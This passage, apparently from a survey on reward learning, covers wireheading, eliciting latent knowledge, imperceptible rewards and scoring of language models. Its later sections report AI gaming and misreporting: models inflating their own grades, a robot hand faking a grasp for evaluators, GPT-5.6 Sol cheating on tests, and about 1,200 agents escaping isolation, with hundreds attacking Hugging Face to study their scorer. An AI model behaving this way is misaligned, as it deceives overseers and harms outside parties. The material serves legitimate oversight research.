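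Byrnes replied that an agent in a complicated world can only predict what the reward function will return. But he denied that this made his agent a reward maximiser, because the agent scores plans with its present value function, much as Dewey's agent uses its present U. The reward calculator is more like an outside editor. When the agent does something bad, the calculator finds whatever motivated the action and makes that less attractive to the agent. The agent may or may not come to find wireheading desirable, just as some people are hedonists and others are not. Byrnes accepted that the agent could have a reason to stop the calculator from making these changes.

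This answers the claim that learning from rewards automatically creates an incentive to wirehead, but it doesn't settle what the value function will contain. Demski found it hard to see what evidence would rule out a wireheading interpretation of past rewards, and he doubted that rewards should be the only feedback people give.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns its model of the game together with its value estimates and its policy, whereas AlphaZero plans with the game's true rules. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that MuZero's model is trained to predict future rewards, values and policies, not the next state or observation. It cites a study which found that the resulting model can diverge considerably from how the game actually unfolds.

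The divergence may do no harm in a game if the predictions are good enough for choosing moves. It matters for objectives like Hibbard's, because the model has to represent the room only as far as the room affects later rewards. If the lamp stays by the thermometer, every reading will be warm, and the model can leave out the temperature of the room. A designer who then wrote "the temperature of the room" as the objective would find no variable to match it. Training the model to predict a wide range of observations makes a suitable variable more likely to exist, but someone still has to identify it in the model.

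### Demski's bridge

Designers who can't describe what they want can give examples instead. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares calls learning from labelled examples "inductive value learning" and discusses its open problems. Demski explores the difficulty using the example of a system that has to learn to build bridges.

In the simplest version, designers train a classifier to tell camera footage of successful bridge-building from everything else, and the system acts to produce footage that the classifier labels a success. It can do so by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add examples with a television in front of the lens and label them "not a bridge". But they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning after they finish training the classifier.

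Demski's next version resembles Hibbard's approach but uses a trained classifier instead of a written description. The system first learns a model of the world by trying to predict well, without reference to any goal. A separate classifier then learns which states of the model count as successful bridge-building. If the system considers a new way of fooling its camera, the classifier can reject the plan because the modelled world contains no bridge.

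This solves the problem with the video, but the labels create another. People labelled the training examples, and the system's model of the world includes those people and their labelling. The classifier might therefore learn to identify either bridges or whatever people labelled as bridges.

| Situation | Label in the training data | "A bridge" | "What people labelled a bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
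| A real bridge | yes | yes | yes |
| A video of a bridge, and the labeller notices | no | no | no |
| A convincing fake, and the labeller is fooled | yes | no | yes |
| A new bridge, built after training | none | yes | no |

The labelling hypothesis matches every label by definition, while the intended hypothesis matches them all only if the labellers never make a mistake. More examples can't rule out the labelling hypothesis, because it will fit whatever labels they are given.

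Even a few wrong labels can strongly favour the labelling hypothesis. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 examples, ten of them with wrong labels. The hypothesis "a bridge, with 1% of labels wrong" gives the full set of labels a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 2⁻⁸¹. The labelling hypothesis gives them a probability of 1. If the learner halves a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit it takes to state, "a bridge" ends up with more weight only if it is at least 81 bits simpler. If the labels contain no mistakes, any advantage in simplicity is enough.

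Demski means the specific situations that people recorded and labelled for this system, so the new bridge in the table does not count. An agent with that goal would have no reason to build bridges. A commenter worried about a related hypothesis, "things that cause a person to label them a bridge". Under this second hypothesis, an agent might produce images designed to overwhelm a labeller's judgement.

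Another commenter asked whether this was ordinary overfitting, as when a system that has learned to play the piano in a green room treats the room as part of playing the piano. The cases are similar, but the designers could fix the piano problem by moving the piano to another room. They can't do the equivalent here, because every labelled example they provide has been labelled by someone. Cohen's robot could at least separate its two models by trying the lamp, whereas here the labels are already in the data and no experiment will change them.

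The argument shows that the data can't favour "a bridge", but not that training will produce the other hypothesis, which is more complicated because it refers to people, records and labels as well as bridges. One reply, in the spirit of Turner's account of reward, is that a system might learn to care about bridges before it knows anything about its labellers, which would leave later training little to correct. This works only if the order in which a network learns things has a lasting effect. If all the hypotheses are available from the start and training merely strengthens those that fit best, the order gives little protection against the other hypothesis.

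In Demski's last version, people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. For instance, they might classify an imagined case, such as a structurally sound bridge in a world where nobody has ever labelled anything. This counts as a bridge under the intended hypothesis but not under the labelling hypothesis. Answering "yes" can therefore separate the two, provided that the system treats the answer as a judgement about the imagined world and not as one more label to fit. However, people have to understand what the system is proposing, and explaining a learned model in human terms is a hard problem that Demski does not claim to have solved.

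### When the model changes

Another problem is that the model may change after the designers attach an objective to it. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, where "ontology" means the kinds of things a model contains. Suppose the robot first divides rooms into warm and cold, and later learns a better model with separate temperatures for the ceiling and the floor. Its objective still refers to "warm", which the new model doesn't contain.

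De Blanc proposed matching states in the new model to states in the old model that respond to actions as similarly as possible, then using the matches to assign utilities to the new states. If "warm" had a utility of 1 and "cold" had a utility of 0, a room with a warm ceiling and a cold floor might match both equally well and get 0.5. But if the owner's baby is playing on the floor, the room's utility should be closer to 0. The method can miss this because it preserves what the old model predicted, which may differ from what the owner cared about.

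In Demski's version, which uses a classifier on model states, a simpler solution is to retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes, which keeps it accurate on those examples. But if the ceiling and floor were always warm or cold together in the training data, "warm ceiling", "warm floor" and "both warm" fit the labels equally well. The old model could not represent the difference, so nobody had a reason to collect examples that would distinguish them.

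John Wentworth's "pointers problem" applies a similar thought to people, who also have models of the world and care about many things that are latent variables in those models. A parent wants a child to be happy, even when the parent will never find out. An AI system trying to satisfy the parent would have to identify what in its own model corresponds to happiness in the parent's model. Its model may divide the world differently and have no single matching variable. The parent's variable may also correspond to nothing real, like the holiness that de Font-Reaulx's Kurt tries to maximise. Better predictions do not remove this difficulty, since a system could predict the physical world perfectly without being able to identify which part of it a person's word refers to.

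### Asking the model what it knows

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem as one of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and learns to predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief replaced the diamond with a picture of it, the cameras would still show a diamond, but the system's model might contain the information that the real one was gone. The designers want to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

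Designers can train a reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. One reporter that fits these cases translates the system's model of the world into plain language. Another predicts and reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage. The two agree wherever people judge correctly. Where the footage misleads people, the reporter that imitates them fits their labels better, just as "what people labelled a bridge" fits the labels better than "bridge" does.

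A successful reporter could provide the input that a model-based reward function needs. In the heated room, designers would use the reporter to check whether the robot's own model represents the room as warm, and would base the reward on that result instead of the thermometer reading. Strong optimisation against the reporter could then bring back the difficulty that Everitt and colleagues describe, because the robot would look for internal states that the reporter misreads.

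Testing a reporter requires cases where the experimenters know that somebody tampered with a measurement, but the training labels don't show it. Redwood Research built four text datasets of such cases in 2023. A language model learns to predict several measurements of the same outcome, and when all of them are positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome really occurred. The detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but still made mistakes.

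## Learning when rewards cannot be perceived

The owner of a vault wants the diamond inside to be there every day, even when nobody checks, so a system guarding it can succeed or fail without receiving any sign of it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents in this position, for which a reward exists at each step but can only be estimated by an experiment, which may require some sacrifice. Kosoy's everyday example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity. If her donation saves a life in Africa, she will probably never see the result.

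### A case that no agent can learn

The obvious model is a POMDP in which the reward depends on the hidden state. Kosoy shows with a small example that such a problem may be impossible to learn. An agent starts in a neutral state with a reward of 0.5. At each step it presses one of two buttons. One button always leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent knows these rewards but not which button is which, and it considers both possibilities equally likely. All the states look the same, so the agent can't learn which button is which, no matter what it presses.

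With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the good button would have a return of

0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5

An agent that doesn't know the truth averages 0.5 per step whatever it does, so its expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Its *Bayesian regret*, the average shortfall against an agent that does know, is 4.5. For any γ the regret is γ/(2(1 − γ)), or nearly half a point per step when γ is close to 1. In a learnable problem, the regret per step would shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1, because early mistakes matter less to an agent that looks further ahead.

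It may seem simpler to replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has done and observed. The model-based reward for the heated room, the probability that the room is warm, works this way. The replacement doesn't change the expected return of any policy, since averaging the averages gives the same total. But it does change the regret:

| | Hidden reward | Expected reward |
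|---|---|---|
| Return of an agent that knows the good button | 9.5 | 5 |
| Return of an agent that doesn't know | 5 | 5 |
| Regret | 4.5 | 0 |

The expected reward is 0.5 at every step, even for the agent that knows which button is good, because the formula computes the expectation as if nobody knew. The regret therefore falls to zero although the agent has learned nothing. The replacement is safe for comparing policies under fixed beliefs, but not for judging whether an agent has learned. Kosoy adds that the expected reward is usually a more complicated function, so a general-purpose algorithm may need much more computation to maximise it.

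### States defined by what they would show

In the button example, the good and bad states differ only in their labels. Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of each sequence of observations under every course of action the agent might follow. Two states that give all the same probabilities are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The three states in the button example are all the same instrumental state.

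The definition is recursive. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action. A longer one also gives the instrumental state that follows each action and observation. Suppose the robot in the heated room can either read the thermometer or touch the far wall, and each test comes out warm or cold. A one-step state is then a pair (x, y), where x is the probability that the thermometer reads warm and y is the probability that the wall feels warm. The possible states fill a square. A warm room is (1, 1), a cold room is (0, 0), and a cold room where a visitor holds a lamp to the thermometer is (1, 0).

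An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous affine function of these states. "Affine" means that for any states μ and μ′ and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)μ′) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(μ′)

If a coin toss decides whether the robot is in μ or μ′, no experiment can distinguish this from a single state with the averaged probabilities. The reward of the averaged state must therefore equal the average reward. The function R = y, which depends only on the wall, satisfies this condition, but a reward of 1 for "both tests would come out warm" does not. Under this rule, a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives an average reward of 0.5, and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 0, but a robot with time for only one test gets a warm result half the time in both cases. A robot that can do both tests can tell the cases apart, so the rule becomes acceptable.

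Continuity means that for any margin of error, there is some number of steps after which observations can't change the reward by more than that margin.

Because the definition mentions only actions and observations, the reward function applies to any model the agent might adopt, which avoids ontological crises. However, designers usually start with an objective that refers to things in one particular model. Kosoy leaves open how to extend such an objective to all instrumental states, but suggests looking for the simplest extension.

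### An experiment for every reward

Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state the agent was in when the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and produces a bounded score defines an instrumental reward function.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single result can be far off. Suppose R = 0.25x + 0.75y. The robot can choose the thermometer with probability 0.25 and the wall with probability 0.75, then score 1 for a warm result and 0 for a cold one. In the cold room with the lamp, the true reward is 0.25, but the experiment gives a score of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. In general, the theorem allows scores from −2 to 2 for a reward between 0 and 1.

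Experiments can also destroy what they measure. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. Its levers move machinery around some scrap metal in the box, and it hears sounds that hint at what is happening. Mice inside keep disturbing the metal. The agent can open a shutter and look in, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins whatever the agent has built. To have paperclips most of the time, the agent has to keep the shutter closed except for occasional looks to learn which lever movements work.

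In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees every ball and bin perfectly but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it does an experiment. The reward is therefore imperceptible even though the state is fully observable.

The theorem also covers experiments whose results the lamp can distort, such as reading the thermometer once. Touching the wall would reveal the distortion. But if the robot could permanently fix both sensors at "warm", a cold room would be the same instrumental state as a room that always stayed warm, and would have the same reward.

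### How fast an agent can learn

For problems like the ball-sorting one, Kosoy proves a limit on regret. Her algorithm modifies *posterior sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Her version runs the reward experiment between these episodes and varies their length at random. As γ approaches 1, the regret per step is at most a constant times

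∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

Here t is the longest time the experiment can take on average, and τ is the most that an agent can lose in the long run by starting from a worse state. D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are.

If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent looks about 100 times further ahead and the bound falls by a factor of 3.7. The corresponding bound for an agent that perceives its reward has a square root instead of a cube root, so it falls by a factor of 7.1. The full bound also has a term that depends on how varied the possible rules of the environment are. This term shrinks faster than the others, but Kosoy warns it could be large in practice, since realistic models may have an enormous number of states.

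The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent sees the state, and that the experiment's average length is limited. It also assumes τ is finite, which rules out *traps*, or mistakes the agent can never undo. The bound is an average over the agent's initial beliefs, so it guarantees little if those beliefs are badly wrong. Kosoy leaves hidden states for later work, so the bound doesn't cover a heated room with an unseen visitor.

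### When is it worth checking?

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler problem, first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent chooses whether to see its reward, and looking subtracts a fixed amount from its total reward. It earns the reward for that step whether or not it looks.

Suppose the robot has to warm a room once a day and earns an unseen reward of 1 if it succeeds. Using the heater subtracts 0.2. The robot is 80% sure that the heater works, and if the heater is broken, it will stay broken. An electric fire always works but subtracts 0.5. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 a day for the heater and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the fire, so a robot that never checked whether the heater worked would always use it.

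A check costs 1 and shows whether the heater has warmed the room. If the heater is broken, switching to the fire gains 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7 on each remaining day. With n days left, the check is therefore worth

0.2 × 0.7 × n = 0.14n

so it pays if at least eight days remain. Without the fire, the robot could respond to bad news only by leaving the heater off, which saves 0.2 a day. The check would then be worth 0.04n, and the robot would need more than 25 days to recover its cost. The same information is worth less to a robot that can do less with it.

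If each check is right only 60% of the time, one "cold" result lowers the robot's confidence in the heater from 80% to 73%. The heater remains the better choice above 70%, and a "warm" result wouldn't change the robot's choice either, so a robot that considers one check at a time will conclude that checking is worthless. But two independent cold results lower its confidence to 64%, and it should then switch. With n days remaining, the two checks add 0.012n to the expected reward and subtract 2, so they are worthwhile if at least 167 days remain.

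Krueger and colleagues identify this short-sightedness as a general problem. Their "mind-changing cost heuristic" estimates how many consecutive checks it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best. The agent checks only if the total cost of those checks is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the action it currently favours. Once it stops checking, it never resumes, because it learns nothing more and has less and less time to use new information.

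They tested the heuristic on *bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions and the state never changes. The heuristic never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it handled different checking penalties better. A penalty for seeing rewards also makes bandit problems harder in theory. Over n steps, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows as n^(1/2) without the penalty and as n^(2/3) with it. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000. An agent that sees its rewards without penalty can distinguish two nearly equal actions while losing only the small difference between them at each trial, whereas the other agent incurs the full penalty every time it looks. Dividing n^(2/3) by n gives a regret per step of n^(−1/3), the same cube root as in Kosoy's bound. The classification they use also has a "hopeless" category,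 which includes Kosoy's two buttons and in which regret grows in proportion to n.

When actions change the state, some rewards are not worth observing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve a player's decisions. Krueger and colleagues wrote algorithms that estimate how much better an agent would do if it knew the reward for one state and action, then set the number of checks in proportion. These algorithms did best in an environment with many unavoidable states. In a simple chain of ten states, a method that simulated different amounts of checking did better, and never checking did remarkably well when checks carried a large penalty. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to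 planning in which the agent's beliefs form part of the state, so that the planner can account for what the agent would learn from a check.

### When the owner is out

An agent may not be able to see its reward on demand. It may have to wait until its owner comes home, or go to a room with a working sensor. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second process, the *monitor*, to the usual environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including those it doesn't see.

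Suppose a household robot spills water. Its owner would penalise the spill if present, but if the owner is out, the robot receives no feedback. The spill is equally bad in both cases, because the owner's absence changes only what the robot observes. A robot that treats missing feedback as approval will learn to be careless when it is alone.

Parisi and colleagues compared five ways to handle unseen rewards in a three-by-three grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. In one version, the agent could see its reward at any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. Another added squares with a reward of −10. In the hardest version, the agent had to press a button in one square to turn monitoring on or off, and lost 0.2 per step while monitoring was on.

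| How the agent handles blanks | Pay to see | With penalties | With a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Skips learning on those steps | fails | fails | fails |
| Learns separate values for the two rewards and maximises their sum | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Learns separate values and puts the environment's first | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Fills them in from a learned model of the reward | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

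"Succeeds" means that the agent learned the best policy within 10,000 steps, and each method gave the same result in all 100 runs. Agents that counted missing rewards as 0 walked over the penalty squares with monitoring off. Agents that skipped steps with missing rewards learned how to act only when monitoring was on, so they either kept it on all the way to the goal, losing reward for it, or moved at random when it was off. The successful agent kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each state and action in the environment, and used this average whether monitoring was on or off.

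Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges on the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to keep returning to every combination of environment and monitor state. Every reward must be visible in some of those combinations. The monitor must show either the true reward or nothing, which excludes the lamp and other corrupted rewards.

Exploration is harder than usual even when these conditions hold. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are optimistic: they assume that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates why this fails, using a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes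 the nearer one. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its estimate, and it takes the same coin every time. It never presses the button, because pressing it brings only the penalty.

Their remedy is to explore without reference to reward. The agent tracks which combination of state and action it has tried least, and goes there if it has neglected it for too long. It finds the way by learning value functions like those the demons in *Horde* learn, each with a signal of 1 for reaching one particular combination. The agent can always observe that signal. In tests on several small grids with different monitors, only this method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Plain optimism worked best when rewards were visible and the environment had no randomness.

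Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider rewards that the agent can never see. In their example, one path leads to gold bars and another to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. Their algorithm eventually assumes the worst about the second path and takes the gold. It remains optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times, and a separate exploration routine keeps pessimism from stopping its search for rewards that are merely hard to see. The paper gives the first limit on how many steps such an agent needs. The algorithm beat the one from *Beyond Optimism* on about four dozen benchmarks, and it learned even faster when it knew the monitor's rules in advance.

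Pessimism doesn't help with Kosoy's two buttons, because the worst case is a reward of 0 for both. It can even lead to a worse choice. If a third button gave a known reward of 0.3, the pessimistic agent would choose it, although picking at random between the first two would average 0.5. The method uses the worst case for each unseen reward separately, so it doesn't account for one of the two buttons having to be good.

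An agent might also infer some unseen rewards from similar ones it has seen. If the owner penalises spills in the kitchen but never watches the robot water the plants, the robot could infer that spills while watering are bad too. If that inference were wrong, the robot would observe nothing to correct it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the framework to reward models that generalise from observed rewards to unobserved ones.

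### After the agent's end, and beyond any experiment

The first problem Kosoy lists is the agent's death. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. The theory assumes an endless series of observations, so we could let the robot receive a special "dead" observation forever after it dies. But then every death leads to the same instrumental state, and the reward is the same whether or not the person survives. We could also treat the robot as a "ghost" that continues to observe the world but can't act, though Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.

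Death is usually also a trap, meaning a permanent mistake, and Kosoy's regret bound excludes traps. An agent that learns by trial and error can't always discover which mistakes are permanent without making one. One response is to ask only that the agent choose well given its initial beliefs. This allows rewards of any kind, but it doesn't guarantee how well the agent will do in its actual environment, and the best choice is generally too hard to compute. Kosoy prefers *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can hand decisions to an advisor who knows about the traps. If the advisor acted to shut the agent down, the agent would help. She thinks it plausible that a regret bound exists for this case, but leaves the proof for future work.

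The theory also excludes values that no experiment can detect. Kosoy's example is a version of Alice who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to anything observable. If the aim is to guarantee learning, excluding such values is an advantage, since the button example shows that no algorithm could succeed with them. But an agent can choose sensibly without that guarantee. If it starts out 70% sure that a particular button is the good one, pressing it yields an average reward of 0.7 per step, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random, even though the agent will never find out whether it was right.

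The restriction is too narrow to describe what people care about. If two animals behaved identically in every possible test but only one felt pain, many people would still care which one it was. The restriction also excludes facts that others can easily check. Anyone at the scene can see whether the bodyguard's client survived, but the theory excludes this fact if the robot itself could not observe it.

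If spilled water dries without a trace, the floor is in the same instrumental state as one that was never wet. Kosoy defines a broader class of "semi-instrumental" rewards, which can also depend on the agent's history, so they could penalise the spill as long as the robot remembers it. The drawback of this broader class is that any behaviour is optimal under some reward in it.

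## Scores and feedback in language models

A large language model is another learner that usually can't perceive its reward. In training, a score for the model's answer goes to the program that adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The score doesn't have to appear in the model's input.

### From predicted words to scored answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). If it assigned probability q to the token that came next, its loss is −ln q, which is called surprise in active inference. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and the update raises that probability. The token is then added to the input for the next prediction, so it serves first as a training target and then as an observation. This process does not favour true sentences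 over false ones.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes a whole answer and receives a score from a person, a *reward model* (a network trained to predict people's judgements) or an automatic test, such as one that runs a program and checks its output. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal description, in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward may arrive only at the end of the answer. In that case, a single number may be the only information about which of a thousand tokens were good choices.

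Developers can also show the model its score. Suppose a program passes eight of ten tests. If a trainer uses the 0.8 to change the weights from θ to θ′, the next answer comes from

π_θ′(answer | task)

If somebody instead writes "Reward: 0.8" under the program and asks for another attempt, the weights stay the same and the next answer comes from

π_θ(answer | task, earlier answers, their scores)

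A score that only updates the weights can shape behaviour without the model ever representing the score, and Turner's argument relies on this possibility. A score in the input is an observation, and it affects the next answer only if the model responds to that text. Both can happen in one training run, as when a coding agent runs tests and reads the results while it works, and its developers then use the final score to update its weights.

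### Rewards written into the prompt

Song and colleagues tested whether a model with fixed weights can learn from scores in its input. After each attempt at a task, they added the attempt and its score to the prompt for the next attempt. In the Game of 24, the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. A separate call to GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24.

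| Method | Feedback between attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the prompt | Numbers | 90% |
| Best-of-n sampling | None, but a correct checker picks the best answer | 49% |
| Self-Refine | The model's written criticism of its answer | 47% |
| Reflexion | The model's written reflections on its attempts | 44% |

Numbers therefore worked better than words here, even though the same model produced both. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards. In another test, the model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and it kept improving over 200 attempts, while best-of-n sampling and Reflexion soon levelled off. Song and colleagues conclude that the model carries out reinforcement learning as it reads the prompt.

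If a language model learns from the scores in its prompt, false scores should mislead it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), using two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that Song and colleagues had also used. In one condition they flipped the rewards, so that the best attempts had the lowest scores. In others they chose rewards at random or left them out. The main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, improved about as much with random rewards or none as with true ones. With flipped rewards it did slightly worse at programming, but still much better than with no earlier attempts in its prompt.

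In that experiment, each condition led to different new attempts, so the prompts could come to differ in more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore gave six models identical sets of five earlier attempts and varied only the rewards. Out of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without earlier attempts. In another 133, the model improved, but flipped or random rewards helped at least as much as true ones. True rewards beat both alternatives in only 14. This count probably understates the effect of rewards, because the 133 include ties. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would still beat both alternatives by chance in at least a third of the 147 combinations that improved.

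Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied its earlier attempts. With no attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of its new programs had the same structure as one of ten stored attempts. Showing it the ten attempts without rewards raised the share to 34.3%. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the rate only from 30.5% to about 27%, and telling it to try a different direction hardly changed the rate.

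The model responded to rewards in the expected direction. In a comparison using the worst attempt, the effect was at most 14% of the effect of showing an attempt at all. But showing the best attempt raised the copying rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding true rewards raised it to 3.0%, so the reward had the larger effect there. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a larger effect than either, raising the rate to 13.2%.

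In these experiments, behaviour depended far more on the task than on the score. Programs with their middle lines shuffled helped about as much as intact ones, while attempts at a different problem roughly halved the average result. The two groups' findings conflict on ScienceWorld, where removing rewards hurt performance in only one of the studies. For that task, Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and gave it more explicit instructions about exploring and exploiting. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion weights. Flipping the scores in the abstract-writing task would be a better test than either group ran, because the model can't already know the answer and has less to gain from imitating itself.

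### Models that grade themselves

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 scored its own work without the scores becoming useless. Its weights were fixed, so a generous grade could not make it more generous. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed that protection. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion weights on single-digit arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles. There were three conditions:

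| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

A model that graded its own answers, with the grade as its reward, could get the maximum reward for any answer by giving it a 1. On summarisation, the reward of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95. The quality of its summaries, measured by their overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

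In the honest condition, where high grades earned nothing, grades on summaries exceeded true quality by about 0.55. When the grade was the reward, they exceeded it by about 0.92. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that training did not penalize. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

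Behaviour clearly tracked the score, but a habit of writing high grades would explain this without any desire for reward, much like the heating robot's habit of using the lamp. The poor summaries can also be explained without a motive, because when the grade alone determines the reward, the reward contains no information about how to write a better summary. The second model, Mistral-7B, still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

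### When the evaluator sees only part

External evaluators also make mistakes, which can be systematic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball from the camera's angle.

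Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 and each second of waiting at −1. A real grasp takes four seconds, while moving the hand in front of the ball takes one.

| Behaviour | What happened | What the evaluator believes | True value | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | grasp, 4 seconds | grasp, 4 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| Hand in front of ball | no grasp, 1 second | grasp, 1 second | −1 | 9 |

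The evaluator is sincere and applies the right values, but training on their feedback reinforces the fake grasp. More feedback of the same kind would only reinforce it further.

Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. Let g be the value of a grasp and t the value of a second. The two rows then give

g + 4t = 6

g + t = 9

so t = −1 and g = 10. The learner applies these values to what really happened. The fake grasp now gets −1 and the real one gets 6, and the mistaken praise has become useful evidence that the evaluator likes grasps.

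The correction depends on the designers modeling the evaluator's beliefs correctly. If they wrongly assumed that the evaluator had seen through the trick, the second equation would be t = 9. The first would then give g = −30, and the learner would conclude that the evaluator strongly dislikes grasps and strongly likes waiting.

Even an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs can leave the values ambiguous. Suppose the hand sometimes scratches the table out of the camera's view. The evaluator always believes there are no scratches, so the value of a scratch is multiplied by zero in every equation, and no amount of feedback can reveal it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough to linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

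In 2024, Lang and colleagues treated an evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over the possible step-by-step sequences of events. They showed in toy examples that modelling such beliefs can help a system learn from feedback. Lang and Forré think people are more likely to judge by a few general features, like the grasp and the delay here. Since nobody has a complete list of those features, they also work out when a broader model can replace the exact one. The broader model must be able to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal features of large AI models.

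A learner also needs to know what really happened before it can apply the corrected values. If the AI system alone knows that the hand missed the ball, designers again face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Agents that study their scorers

Evaluators of recent models have seen agents look for weaknesses in automatic tests. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find out what hidden tests contained.

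The cheating made the results hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three reliable. It also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate does not reflect only the model's tendencies.

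A larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main aim seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

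Within hours the agents could produce the answers the tasks required. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They had inferred this from a published description, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the answers would have passed. A fixed habit of submitting any answer that matches would not explain why they kept working.

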